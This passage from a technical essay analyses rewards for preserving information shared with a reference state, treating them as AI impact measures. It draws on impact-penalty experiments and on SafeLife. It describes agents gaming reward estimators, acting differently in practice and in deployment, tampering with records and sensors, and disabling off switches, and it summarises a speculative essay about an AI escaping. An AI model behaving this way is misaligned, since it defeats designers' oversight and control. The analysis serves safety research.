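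Borbely also tried cutting both files into pieces and placing similar pieces side by side, so that the compressor could find the repeats. This raised bzip2's accuracy from 30% to 52%. A simpler version alternates pieces from the two files in order, which assumes that similar material is in similar positions. A designer who used this version would compare each place mainly with its own past, so migrating birds would look like a loss again.

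Compressors also miss similarities that aren't literal repeats. Serbian can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, and Cebrián Ramos notes that the distance between the two versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is very high once the shared formatting is removed. This limitation is partly useful, because a scrambled forest would often score almost zero with gzip, whereas it gets the maximum score with exact shared information. But gzip would also penalize a harmless change of format in the same way.

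### Estimating from samples

The Shannon version of shared information avoids compressors, but it needs a distribution over starting worlds. A designer could generate N practice worlds, let the agent act in each, and estimate the mutual information from the N pairs of starting and final states. A cautious designer would want a lower bound that the true value almost certainly exceeds, so that the agent gets credit only for information it has preserved.

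McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a bound can never be large. Take any method whose lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the method reports no more than

2 ln N + 5

The limit is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. With a million practice worlds, the limit is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. To certify the 400 bits of the forest from the first section, the designer would need about 10⁵⁹ practice worlds.

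The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Suppose you draw a million tickets from a lottery and they are all different. There might be 10¹⁰⁰ kinds of ticket, but a lottery with only a hundred trillion kinds would almost certainly have given a million different tickets too. This sample isn't enough to tell the two lotteries apart, so a valid lower bound on entropy has to allow for the smaller one, whose entropy is only about 47 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

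If the designer used the certified figure as the reward, an agent that preserved 400 bits and one that preserved 100 would both score about 47. An agent would therefore have no reason to preserve anything above that level.

The theorem still allows good estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict p on its own and another to predict p from o, then subtracting the second model's average error from the first's. In a test where the true value was 106 nats, this method gave 104, while a popular alternative, contrastive predictive coding, gave 4.85, the most it could give with batches of 128 samples. However, they tuned every method's settings against the true value, which a designer wouldn't know. The subtraction method also gave sensible results for pairs of news articles, about 120 bits for related pairs and slightly below zero for shuffled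 ones. But its estimate can be too high or too low, and the method gives no way to tell which.

Newer estimators of mutual information are still inaccurate when samples are scarce or the true value is large. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested one on data with a true value of 4 bits. It gave 3.51 bits from 16,384 samples and 1.14 bits from 256. A check for unreliable estimates correctly flagged the 3.51-bit estimate, but the 1.14-bit estimate passed the formal criterion, and its error showed only when the paper further examined how estimates varied with sample size. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) also finds that estimates level off when the true value is high.

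### How an agent could exploit the errors

A scientist can reduce these errors through careful work, but an agent that earns reward from the estimate has a reason to look for them and make them larger. The examples below are based on how the estimators work, not on experiments with such agents.

In theory, conditional complexity gives almost no credit for a thousand copies of a library. But gzip counts every copy longer than 32 KB as almost entirely new, so the agent could earn a large reward by copying.

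The order of the files matters when estimating shared information. If o comes after p, the estimate is C(o) − [C(p followed by o) − C(p)]. This can't exceed C(o) as long as adding o never shortens the compressed file, so the agent can't inflate the reward without limit. But with this order, gzip would compare o mainly with the last 32 KB of p. If the description of the world ends with a particular warehouse, the agent could store a copy of a small o there and neglect everything else.

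The two-model method has a different weakness. If the second model is better than the first at predicting some pattern even without o, the subtraction counts the improvement as shared information, and the agent could fill the world with that pattern. Estimating how well p predicts o, instead of the reverse, is safer because the agent can't change the starting worlds and so can't make them harder to predict without p.

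A certified lower bound is harder to inflate, but it holds only for worlds drawn the same way as the samples. An agent that can tell a practice world from the real one could preserve everything while it is in the practice world, then stop preserving anything once it is in the real one.

### Changing the record or the sensors

The agent could also change the estimator's input, if it can edit the stored copy of o. In the 1,000-bit world, it could replace the record of the forest with the results of 1,000 coin tosses and write the same results across the land. The shared information would rise from 400 to 1,000 bits, because its upper limit depends on the stored record. An agent rewarded for conditional complexity would erase the record, so that everything already in the world counted as new.

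Tampering with the sensors works just as well. An agent could play recordings from the first day to the cameras while it cut down the forest, and the measured shared information would stay at its maximum. If the reward were for conditional complexity instead, the agent would show the cameras random static.

A designer can protect o fairly well. Several institutions could keep copies that nobody can overwrite and publish a short cryptographic hash of the record so that anyone could check it for changes. This would stop the agent from choosing an easier target or raising the upper limit on its reward. A fixed record also stops o from drifting as people update it, since that drift would let slow losses go unnoticed.

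Storing the reference file securely does not protect p, which has to come from new measurements every time. It also can't correct a poor choice of features or add anything the designers did not record on the first day. A species still undiscovered then would have no protection of its own.

Keeping o fixed also causes trouble when the equipment changes. Cameras wear out, and new ones save pictures in different formats and resolutions. A compressor would detect few similarities between the old and new pictures, much as it does with Serbian text in two different alphabets, so replacing the cameras might look the same as the whole world vanishing. The designers would have to keep the old equipment running indefinitely or convert new measurements into the old format. If they chose conversion, the agent could tamper with the conversion software, and the protected copy of o would not help detect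 it.

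## How an anchored complexity reward becomes an impact measure

If the designer solves these problems and can measure both states exactly, the reward for shared information creates the same incentives as an impact measure, which AI safety researchers developed for a different purpose. *Impact Regularization* (Turner and Multicore) gives the example of an AI rewarded only for crossing a room. The AI earns the most reward by sprinting across and making a huge mess, so the designer adds a penalty for affecting the surroundings.

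### From a reward for survival to a penalty for loss

As the first section showed, shared information and lost information add up to the complexity of the original state, so

I(o:p) ≈ K(o) − K(o|p)

Because K(o) is fixed, a reward for shared information and a penalty on lost information rank possible worlds in the same order, although small approximation errors could swap two worlds with very close scores.

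Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward of an agent with an impact penalty as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the agent's task, sₜ₊₁ is the state after its latest action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight on that difference. If the baseline is o, the present state is p and d is K(o|p), the agent receives its task reward minus β times the lost information. That equals the task reward plus β times the shared information, minus the constant βK(o).

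The constant makes no difference if the agent runs for a fixed time, but it matters if the agent can influence when it stops. If scoring ends at shutdown, an agent that earns 400 points a day for an intact forest loses all its future points when somebody switches it off. With the equivalent penalty, the agent scores zero a day at best, and if ten bits have already been lost, it loses ten points a day until it stops. A designer who wants a working off switch therefore has a reason to choose the penalty.

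The designer also has to choose β. The penalty has to be small enough to let the agent break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough to make it walk around a vase in its path. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a very high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. She warned that steps that are too large might skip the safe range. Measuring loss in bits makes β harder to choose, because an egg may take more bits to describe than a vase.

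### Penalising additions as well

A penalty on lost information does not cover anything new. A designer who wants to penalise additions too can include K(p|o), the complexity of the present state conditional on the original.

K(p|o) alone is not an adequate measure of distance, because it is zero for both a levelled forest and an untouched one. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) points out that a very short program can turn any string into the empty string, even though a long random string is not close to the empty string.

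One remedy is to add the two numbers. Bennett and colleagues show that K(o|p) + K(p|o) is about the smallest number of irreversible bit operations needed to turn one state into the other on a computer that otherwise runs reversibly. Their information distance, mentioned earlier, is about the larger of the two numbers. *Information Distance Revisited* (Bauwens, 2018) shows that this approximation can be off by more than a constant, contrary to an earlier claim, but is accurate to within a constant once the distance is at least logarithmic. The correction is too small to matter for a reward that covers a whole forest.

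The 1,000-bit world shows what the two distances penalise.

| Present state | Lost | New | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forest kept, 100 bits of natural growth | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forest levelled, all blank ground | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Forest kept, ground filled with noise | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Forest levelled, other ground filled with noise | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |

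Both distances penalise natural growth, and both rate a bare world above one in which the forest survives beside a lot of noise. The larger-of-the-two version also lets an agent that has added 600 new bits level the forest without further penalty, because the 400 lost bits are fewer than the 600 new ones. The sum avoids this, so it is the better choice for a designer who wants to discourage every change.

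Rewarding K(p|o) does the opposite of all this, because the agent then earns points for the very changes that the sum penalises.

### Recovering the original and reaching it

The impact measure most like a penalty on lost information is **relative reachability**, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced. It compares the states that the agent could still get to from the present with the states it could get to from the baseline. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

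R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The number γ is at most 1. If it is less than 1, slow routes count for less. If it equals 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever getting to y. The penalty is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

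where |S| is the number of possible states. For each state s, the formula takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and then averages over all states.

An older method bases its penalty only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable, but on either route the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the starting position. The agent took the shortest route under the older penalty and the longer one under relative reachability.

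Relative reachability and lost information both ignore gains. But lost information, K(o|p), depends on whether a program could recover the original from the present, while relative reachability depends on whether the agent could return to it.

Information loss and loss of reachability can each occur without the other. Suppose 400 switches spell out a message, and the agent sets them all to zero without keeping a record. No program can recover the message, so all 400 bits are lost. But the agent can still flip the switches into any arrangement, including the old one, so with γ = 1 no reachability is lost. This is because the formula uses the best possible behaviour, even if nobody knows what it is. Now suppose the agent fells a forest and keeps a perfect record of it, but has no way to regrow it. No information is lost, but the agent can no longer reach a state with the forest in it.

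Reachability therefore closes the archive loophole for a weak agent, but not for one that can assemble a forest atom by atom. That agent can reach the old forest from almost anywhere, even after burning it without keeping a record. A designer could deter this by applying both penalties. But an agent that has an archive and can rebuild the forest would avoid both penalties without ever rebuilding it, unless γ is low enough to penalise the time rebuilding takes.

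The penalties also add up differently. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each of which can be whole or broken, and nobody can mend them. Breaking the first vase rules out half of the possible states. Breaking the second rules out half of the remaining states, and breaking the tenth adds less than a thousandth of the maximum penalty. If each vase has its own pattern that takes 50 bits to describe, the agent loses 50 points for the information destroyed with each vase, including the tenth. This is an advantage of counting in bits if people care about the tenth vase as much as the first.

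Neither measure avoids the earlier problem of deciding which features matter. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if there was something special about the water. She would make the description of the world as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. That would leave out the heat and the isotopes, but it requires knowing what those differences are.

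Attainable utility preservation is a related measure based on the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, rather than on which states are reachable. The next section covers its tests.

### The starting state and the sushi dish

Every impact measure needs a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. An anchored reward uses the starting state as its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared that baseline with two others in two tiny worlds containing a conveyor belt.

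In the first world, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without pushing the dish off the belt. The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 rounds with each combination of baseline and penalty, repeated this with 20 random seeds, and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant taking the sushi away.

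With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, since its reward did not depend on the sushi. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, it scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no state with sushi is reachable, so the agent removed the dish to avoid the penalty. The older penalty for failing to return to the start did not have this effect, but only because the agent could never restore the exact starting position, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did. Krakovna later called this an artefact of the grid.

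*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines the incentive for this behaviour. The definition removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty or extra reward meant to prevent damage. There is an interference incentive if some course of action then scores higher than the default, such as doing nothing.

A reward for shared information fails this test whenever the world would lose information by itself and the agent can prevent it. Suppose a campfire is about to destroy 10 of the forest's 400 bits. If the agent does nothing, it scores 390 from tomorrow onwards. If it locks the campers out, it scores 400.

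The definition is especially awkward for proposals that make an anchored reward the whole objective, as the two posts on logical depth do. An impact penalty restrains an agent that has some other task, but under these proposals the agent can raise its score only by preventing losses, which the definition counts as interference.

An agent with an information reward has a milder option than the one in the experiment. It could scan the sushi in detail and then let the person eat it, because the scan preserves the information. But if the designer closes the archive loophole so that only real sushi counts, the agent again has a reason to take the dish away.

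Researchers also call this kind of behaviour **clinginess**. An agent that loses points for everybody's actions has a reason to control everybody. It can also lose points for small disturbances far away, so it might take precautions far away too. Krakovna adds that the agent may try to gain control of its environment to keep the environment stable and stop people from eliminating options.

The designer could try to exempt changes that people choose to make. The agent would then have a reason to do damage through people, for instance by persuading a landowner to cut down the forest. To prevent that, the designer would have to specify which kinds of influence on people are acceptable, which seems hard to do without value judgements.

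### Comparing with a world where the agent did nothing

Another option is the inaction baseline, the state q that the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The designer replaces o with q and penalises K(q|p). The agent's actions can't affect a world in which it never acted, so they can't change K(q), and rewarding I(q:p) is still equivalent to penalising K(q|p).

This baseline solves the sushi problem. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses no reward by letting them. With this baseline, all the penalties in the experiment came close to the best possible score.

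The second conveyor-belt world tests for a different fault. The belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so rescuing it makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent then loses a little reward at every step. With this baseline and γ below 1, relative reachability led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect the points and put the vase back on to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this **offsetting**, because the agent undoes the effects of reaching its goal.

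| Baseline | Takes the sushi away? | Puts the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, if γ is below 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The table gives the results for the usual form of relative reachability, which penalises only losses. With γ = 1 and the inaction baseline, the agent left the vase safe. It could still break the vase later, so it had lost no options and had nothing to offset. With a formula that penalised gains as well as losses, the agent smashed the vase even with γ = 1.

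Penalising gains did help in another test, in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but left it alone when the penalty covered gains too. It also left the switch alone under penalties that used the starting state as a baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising both gains and losses makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. Lost information is like the penalty on losses only and the sum distance is like the penalty on both, so a similar trade-off seems likely for them, although nobody ran this test with either.

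Counting information creates a further difficulty with the inaction baseline. A small difference between two histories soon leads to many accidental ones. If the agent delays one person's journey to work, that person might meet different people, and decades later the world might contain different children. The children who would otherwise have existed are part of q but missing from p. The agent would therefore face an enormous penalty for almost any early action, mostly for effects it could neither foresee nor reverse. Things that would exist in both histories, such as old buildings and species, would still be worth protecting, but they would be a small part of the total.

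Krakovna discussed both issues on AXRP. A world where the agent has never acted diverges from the real one over time, so it seems less and less relevant. Ignoring the distant effects of small actions would let an agent deliberately cause a disaster through a long chain of small events, but penalising those effects creates odd incentives. She thought it might help to make the agent's reasons understandable to people, who could then ask why it had served apricots to a person who wanted biscuits.

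Random events are also a problem. Krakovna and her co-authors proved that a version of reachability with the inaction baseline creates no interference incentive in a deterministic world, but the proof doesn't extend to a world with random events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will come in and eat the sushi. The agent should let them eat it if they come, and shouldn't destroy it if they don't. The agent can't work out from an average over the two cases which baseline applies.

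It is also unclear what doing nothing means outside a grid. If an expensive AI never did anything, its owners would probably replace it, and the replacement's actions would then be part of the baseline.

### Starting the comparison again at every step

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the baseline includes the intact vase and the agent has no reason to smash it. In the 2018 experiments, agents using this baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

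In its simplest form, though, it misses delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes its fall. Researchers deal with this by simulating what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more. The vase breaks in the simulation where the agent has let go but not in the one where it hasn't, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

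Even that isn't enough in an example from the 2020 paper. An agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the breakage, so the agent is penalised for opening the door. But it must open the door anyway to complete its task, and afterwards the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. With the inaction baseline from the start, the vase is safe in the comparison world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

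Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and a useful one. This example led Krakovna to change her mind about the stepwise baseline, which she had thought was clearly better. She now attributes the smashed vase partly to the task reward, which rewarded the agent once for the rescue and didn't require the vase to stay intact. (In the first version of that environment, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again, until she changed the layout.) A reward for every moment that the vase is intact would remove the reason to smash it. This fix is reasonable for vases but much harder to apply to a cure for cancer, because the designer would have to list all the good things that people might do with the extra years.

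A bad default also causes problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no harm, so the agent loses no reward for it. In her talk slides, *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna leaves open whether the stepwise baseline can work in such cases, and whether measuring side effects is useful at all, since an agent might learn from human supervision to avoid them.

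### An anchor that moves

A designer could keep comparing real states but update the reference state as the world changes. The first post on logical depth proposed replacing the description of humanity with a newer one as history progressed, or even updating it in real time.

A fixed anchor doesn't protect a child born after the AI starts, or a painting finished the following year. Once the designer updates o, both count as much as everything else.

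But the equivalence between rewarding survival and penalising loss depends on a fixed K(o). If the anchor is always the previous state, the shared information is

I(pₜ₋₁:pₜ) ≈ K(pₜ₋₁) − K(pₜ₋₁|pₜ)

and the agent's own earlier actions determine the first term. It can raise that term by filling the world with coin tosses and then preserving them, which was the trouble with Salami's objective. Penalising only the second term removes this incentive, because new noise no longer earns anything.

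The loss penalty has a different fault when the anchor moves. Suppose the 400-bit forest loses four bits a year through decay and gains four new ones through growth. The penalty is four points a year, or 800 over two centuries. If the agent razes the forest and leaves blank ground, it loses 400 points in the first year and none afterwards, because a blank world has no information left to lose. A patient agent would therefore raze the forest. With a fixed anchor, the penalty for razing is 400 points every year, which is always worse than the penalty for letting the forest change. The stepwise inaction baseline also avoids the problem, because the decay would happen without the agent and so carries no penalty.

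Small losses can also add up without any step looking serious. If each step preserves 99% of the information from the previous state, and the losses fall evenly on old and new material, the share of the original that remains after 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Half of it has gone after 69 steps. If a step is a day, that takes little more than two months.

The losses may be uneven, and a moving anchor can't distinguish uneven losses from even ones. Suppose the forest always contains 400 bits, four of which change at each step.

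| Which bits change | Penalty at each step | Original bits left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The same four every time | 4 | 396 |
| Four at random | 4 | about 146 |
| Four original ones every time | 4 | 0 |

The first forest is almost untouched and the last has nothing in common with the original, yet both receive the same penalty throughout. With a fixed anchor, their penalties would clearly differ.

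Updating less often doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can time its actions. If the designer replaces o once every ten years, the agent can destroy the forest the evening before an update and lose points for only one night. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent finishes a task, which she called "a bit hacky". This might have a similar weakness, since any damage done before the reset would become part of the new baseline.

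The designer could require people to approve each update, or keep every old anchor and penalise losses from any of them. Approval works only if people notice what has been lost. Keeping all the anchors protects both the original forest and later paintings, but each new anchor gives the agent more to guard, and so more reasons to interfere.

### Leaving humanity alone in order to learn from it

All these designs require someone to give the AI a reason to limit its impact. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a forum essay presented as speculative, argues that a superintelligence with any final goal might come to leave humanity alone without being designed to.

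The argument starts from the idea that learning is compression. An agent that finds better patterns in the world has more accurate beliefs, which help it with almost any goal, so it has a reason to look for complex things it can learn from. According to the essay, simulations can't serve this purpose, because an agent that runs one only works out the consequences of what it already knows. Complexity from outside the agent is therefore valuable, and it is also scarce, because most of the universe is empty and stars are fairly simple. Human civilisation and life on Earth are the largest known source of it.

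Even an AI that wants only paperclips would then have a use for people. It might one day meet a rival that wants to turn the universe into screwdrivers, and something it had learned from humanity could decide which of them wins. Destroying humanity would destroy training data, and interfering would make the data less natural. The essay therefore expects the AI to escape quietly, build its factories far from Earth and leave something behind to watch, which would amount to minimising its impact on us.

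This is close to valuing K(p|o), with the AI's own knowledge in place of o, except that only learnable patterns have value and noise has none. A reward that seemed to encourage the opposite leads to low impact, but only on the assumption that anything the AI makes for itself is worthless for learning.

That premise is doubtful. The essay's example of a sterile simulation is a chess program playing against itself, but programs have become far stronger than any human player this way. As Finzi and colleagues argued, an observer with limited computing power can learn a great deal from the output of rules it already knows. A superintelligence would have more computing power than we do, but still a limited amount.

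A commenter raised a different objection. Of all the ways to arrange matter so that it produces surprising new patterns, why should a flourishing society of happy humans be the best? The AI might learn more from people forced to labour in "the creativity salt mines", from a genetically engineered species that was complex but more compliant, or from a carefully designed chaotic machine. (The essay itself calls humanity "the Potosí mine of pure complexity", an unfortunate comparison, since the Spanish worked that mine with forced labour.)

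The author replied that interference contaminates the data, much as the output of earlier models contaminates a language model's training data. The author's main intuition was that there is more to learn from outside complexity than from simulated complexity, and that people likewise care more about patterns in nature than patterns in computer game worlds.

The reply has some force against the engineered species, because the AI would partly be observing its own design. But contamination is a matter of degree. Scientists often interfere with what they study because experiments can settle questions that observation can't, and a superintelligence curious about people could experiment on them for the same reason. It might leave one population alone as a control group and do as it liked with the rest.

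As evidence, the essay points out that humanity has started to protect wild places, limit contact with the Nicobar islanders and sterilise Mars probes as it has grown more powerful. But people have many motives for doing these things besides learning, and the same growth in power has also driven many species to extinction. Testing whether AI models show a preference for complexity, as the essay suggests, would be more informative.

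Even if the argument is right, it offers little protection while people can still switch the AI off, which is when they would need it most. The essay ranks preserving complexity below the AI's own survival, and expects the AI to leave us alone only if we pose no threat to it.

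## Experiments with complexity rewards and with reference anchors

Nobody appears to have trained an agent on either kind of anchored complexity reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presented a set of small test environments, came close to proposing one when it suggested defining side effects as the information lost compared with a baseline state. Researchers have tested the parts separately, training some agents on complexity rewards without an anchor and others with an anchor but no complexity reward.

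### Visual complexity in a base-building game

Buckley and colleagues measured complexity with an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers (256 in this case) and then tries to redraw the picture from the list. To score a screen from the game, they cut it into squares and passed each one through the first half of the network. Every filter in every layer turns the square into a new image, called a feature map. They added up the entropy of all these maps to get a total, E, and set the reward to

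(E − lowest E so far) / (highest possible E − lowest E so far)

The lowest value so far is only a number, though it looks a little like an anchor. If the agent replaced every building with a different one of equal complexity, the reward would not change.

They argued that noise would score low because the network can't redraw it from a bottleneck smaller than the picture. But their formula only adds up entropy, which may be high for noise, and has no term for how well the network redraws a picture. The experiment included no noisy pictures to test the claim.

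The game uses the graphics and unit statistics of *Command & Conquer: Tiberian Sun*. In each battle, the agent sees an enemy unit and picks one of its own to fight it. If the agent's unit is the more cost-effective of the two, the agent wins, and the program adds a plot of buildings and units to the picture. If the agent loses, the program clears the latest plot.

The experiment compared four reward signals:

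- **Survival signal:** a reward only at the end of the episode.
- **Perfect potential function:** one point for each battle won and minus one for each battle lost.
- **Visual complexity:** the autoencoder score after each battle.
- **Visual entropy:** the number of different pixel values in the picture after each battle.

Agents given any of the last three signals also received the survival signal. Episodes lasted 10, 20 or 40 battles, and Buckley and colleagues ran 250 training sessions for each signal. Agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as agents that were told directly whether they had won, and their lead over agents given only the survival signal grew as episodes became longer. Agents rewarded for visual entropy learned noticeably more slowly when episodes lasted 40 battles.

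The second test used Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The program converted success at balancing into the same pictures of a growing base, over episodes of 50 to 200 steps. Visual entropy clearly beat visual complexity, and even beat the perfect potential function. Buckley and colleagues suspect that noise in the entropy signal made the agent explore more. Entropy, which is based on counting pixel values, is a far cruder measure than the autoencoder, so the two tests don't show that a better measure of complexity makes a better reward.

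The experiments show that a complexity reward can speed up learning when complexity rises with success. In this game it always does, because the program draws the base and the agent only chooses who fights. The agent can't cover the screen with noise or build something ornate but useless. It also can't damage anything except plots it has won, so the experiments couldn't test whether an agent rewarded for complexity would preserve the complexity already around it.

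An anchor would make a big difference even in this simple game. If the reference state were the opening picture of undeveloped terrain, a reward for conditional complexity would still rise as the base grew, so the agent would learn to win. But a reward for information shared with that picture could only fall as buildings covered the terrain, so the agent would do best by losing every battle.

### Compression progress and two buttons

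Schmidhuber's compression progress rewards an agent for getting better at compressing what it has observed. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a reward of this kind, combined with penalties for things such as the energy an agent uses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a limit on what compression progress can achieve. The proof assumes an ideal agent that always finds the shortest descriptions, so the limit doesn't come from poor compression.

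After each observation, their agent chooses the model m that minimises

K(m) + K(h|m)

where h is everything it has done and seen so far. Its reward is the number of bits it saves by describing the same history with the new model instead of the old one.

The agent faces a machine with two buttons. One reveals a hidden fact about the world, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other shows the result of a coin toss. The machine repeats the first result whatever the agent presses later, so an agent that presses the coin-toss button first never learns the fact.

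Both buttons produce the same kind of history, a random bit followed by endless copies of it. A given policy therefore has the same expected reward whichever way the buttons are wired. A policy that earns the highest possible reward and always starts with the same button still earns it if that button is the coin toss. In that case, the agent can only guess the hidden fact and will be wrong half the time.

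This result is fairly narrow. For any fixed way of scoring histories, one of the two wirings has at least one best policy that misses the fact, but other best policies may find it. The proof also assumes that the scorer has no information about which button is which. An anchored scorer might have that information, because the reference state could include a description of the wiring. The proof would then no longer apply, but the anchored reward still might not favour the right button.

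Viteri and colleagues also show that the choice of description language can matter much more for a reward given at every step than for a single complexity score. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, but an agent may be able to earn a constant again at every step. In one language they construct, the best model is always a copy of the whole history, so every update after the first earns at least one point and every policy has an infinite total reward. In another, the best model is always empty, and the agent earns nothing after its first update. An anchored reward for step-to-step improvement could have the same problem.

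### Protecting patterns in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a test suite with a great deal for the agent to protect, whereas the game in Buckley's experiment had nothing. The agent moves around a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, creating and destroying living cells to complete a task. Fragile patterns of green cells represent everything that the task reward leaves out.

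*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife. The forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* had proposed AUP after its author concluded that looking for "effects on the world" was a mistake. AUP instead measures changes in the agent's abilities. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do almost anything else, but an agent that turns the planet into paperclips can't. AUP also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that can suddenly do much more has gained power.

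In SafeLife, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s was

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the task reward, Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue the i-th of n extra goals after its action, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so it uses a version of the stepwise inaction baseline.

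Turner and colleagues used a single extra goal, which they didn't choose by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while an autoencoder learned to summarise each view of the grid as one number. The extra goal was to make that number as large as possible. The agent practised this for a million steps, then spent 3.9 million steps learning its task under the penalty.

To measure side effects, they compared the positions of the green cells at the end of each episode with where those cells would have been if the level had run by itself for the same time. An agent that disturbs nothing scores zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4 to the score.

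They also trained an agent with a simpler penalty, based roughly on how many cells differed from the starting state. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a reference-state anchor in a complicated environment, although the penalty counts cells rather than bits.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
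| Remove red cells | about 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create grey cells while spawners add yellow ones | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state is almost the same as the state the level would have reached by itself. A penalty for leaving the starting state therefore closely matches the researchers' own score. In the fourth task, devices called spawners keep adding yellow cells at random, so the level drifts away from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing. AUP earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward and took 67% as long to finish.

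*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned of a different failure from penalties of this kind, in which the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other agents. A SafeLife agent could resist the spawners to some extent, because no cell next to it can appear or die. But erratic wandering isn't good evidence that it was trying to resist them, and it may have failed to learn the task. The sushi experiment is much clearer evidence of interference.

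A penalty on lost information might have done better in the fourth task. A yellow cell that appears on empty ground changes the count of cells but destroys almost no information about the starting state. Moving an object would also incur a smaller penalty. If a pattern of 20 cells shifts by one place, as many as 40 cells may change, but a program needs only a few bits to encode which way to move it back. A penalty that also covered new information would bring back the old problem, since every random yellow cell adds to K(p|o). These are predictions from the formulas, and they would be fairly easy to test in SafeLife.

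Turner and colleagues tested the AUP agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on a wider variety of levels. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. The researchers were surprised that one extra goal worked better than four or eight, because earlier tests in small grids had suggested the opposite. SafeLife agents can't store an archive of a green pattern, so the experiment doesn't test the easiest way to cheat a reward for shared information.

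### Staying close to a trusted policy

The commenter who criticised Salami's objective recommended penalising an AI for departing from a policy that people know to be safe. Chatbot developers already do something similar. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chatbot and its earlier version. The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot that drifts too far will find nonsensical answers that score well, much like fabricated patterns.

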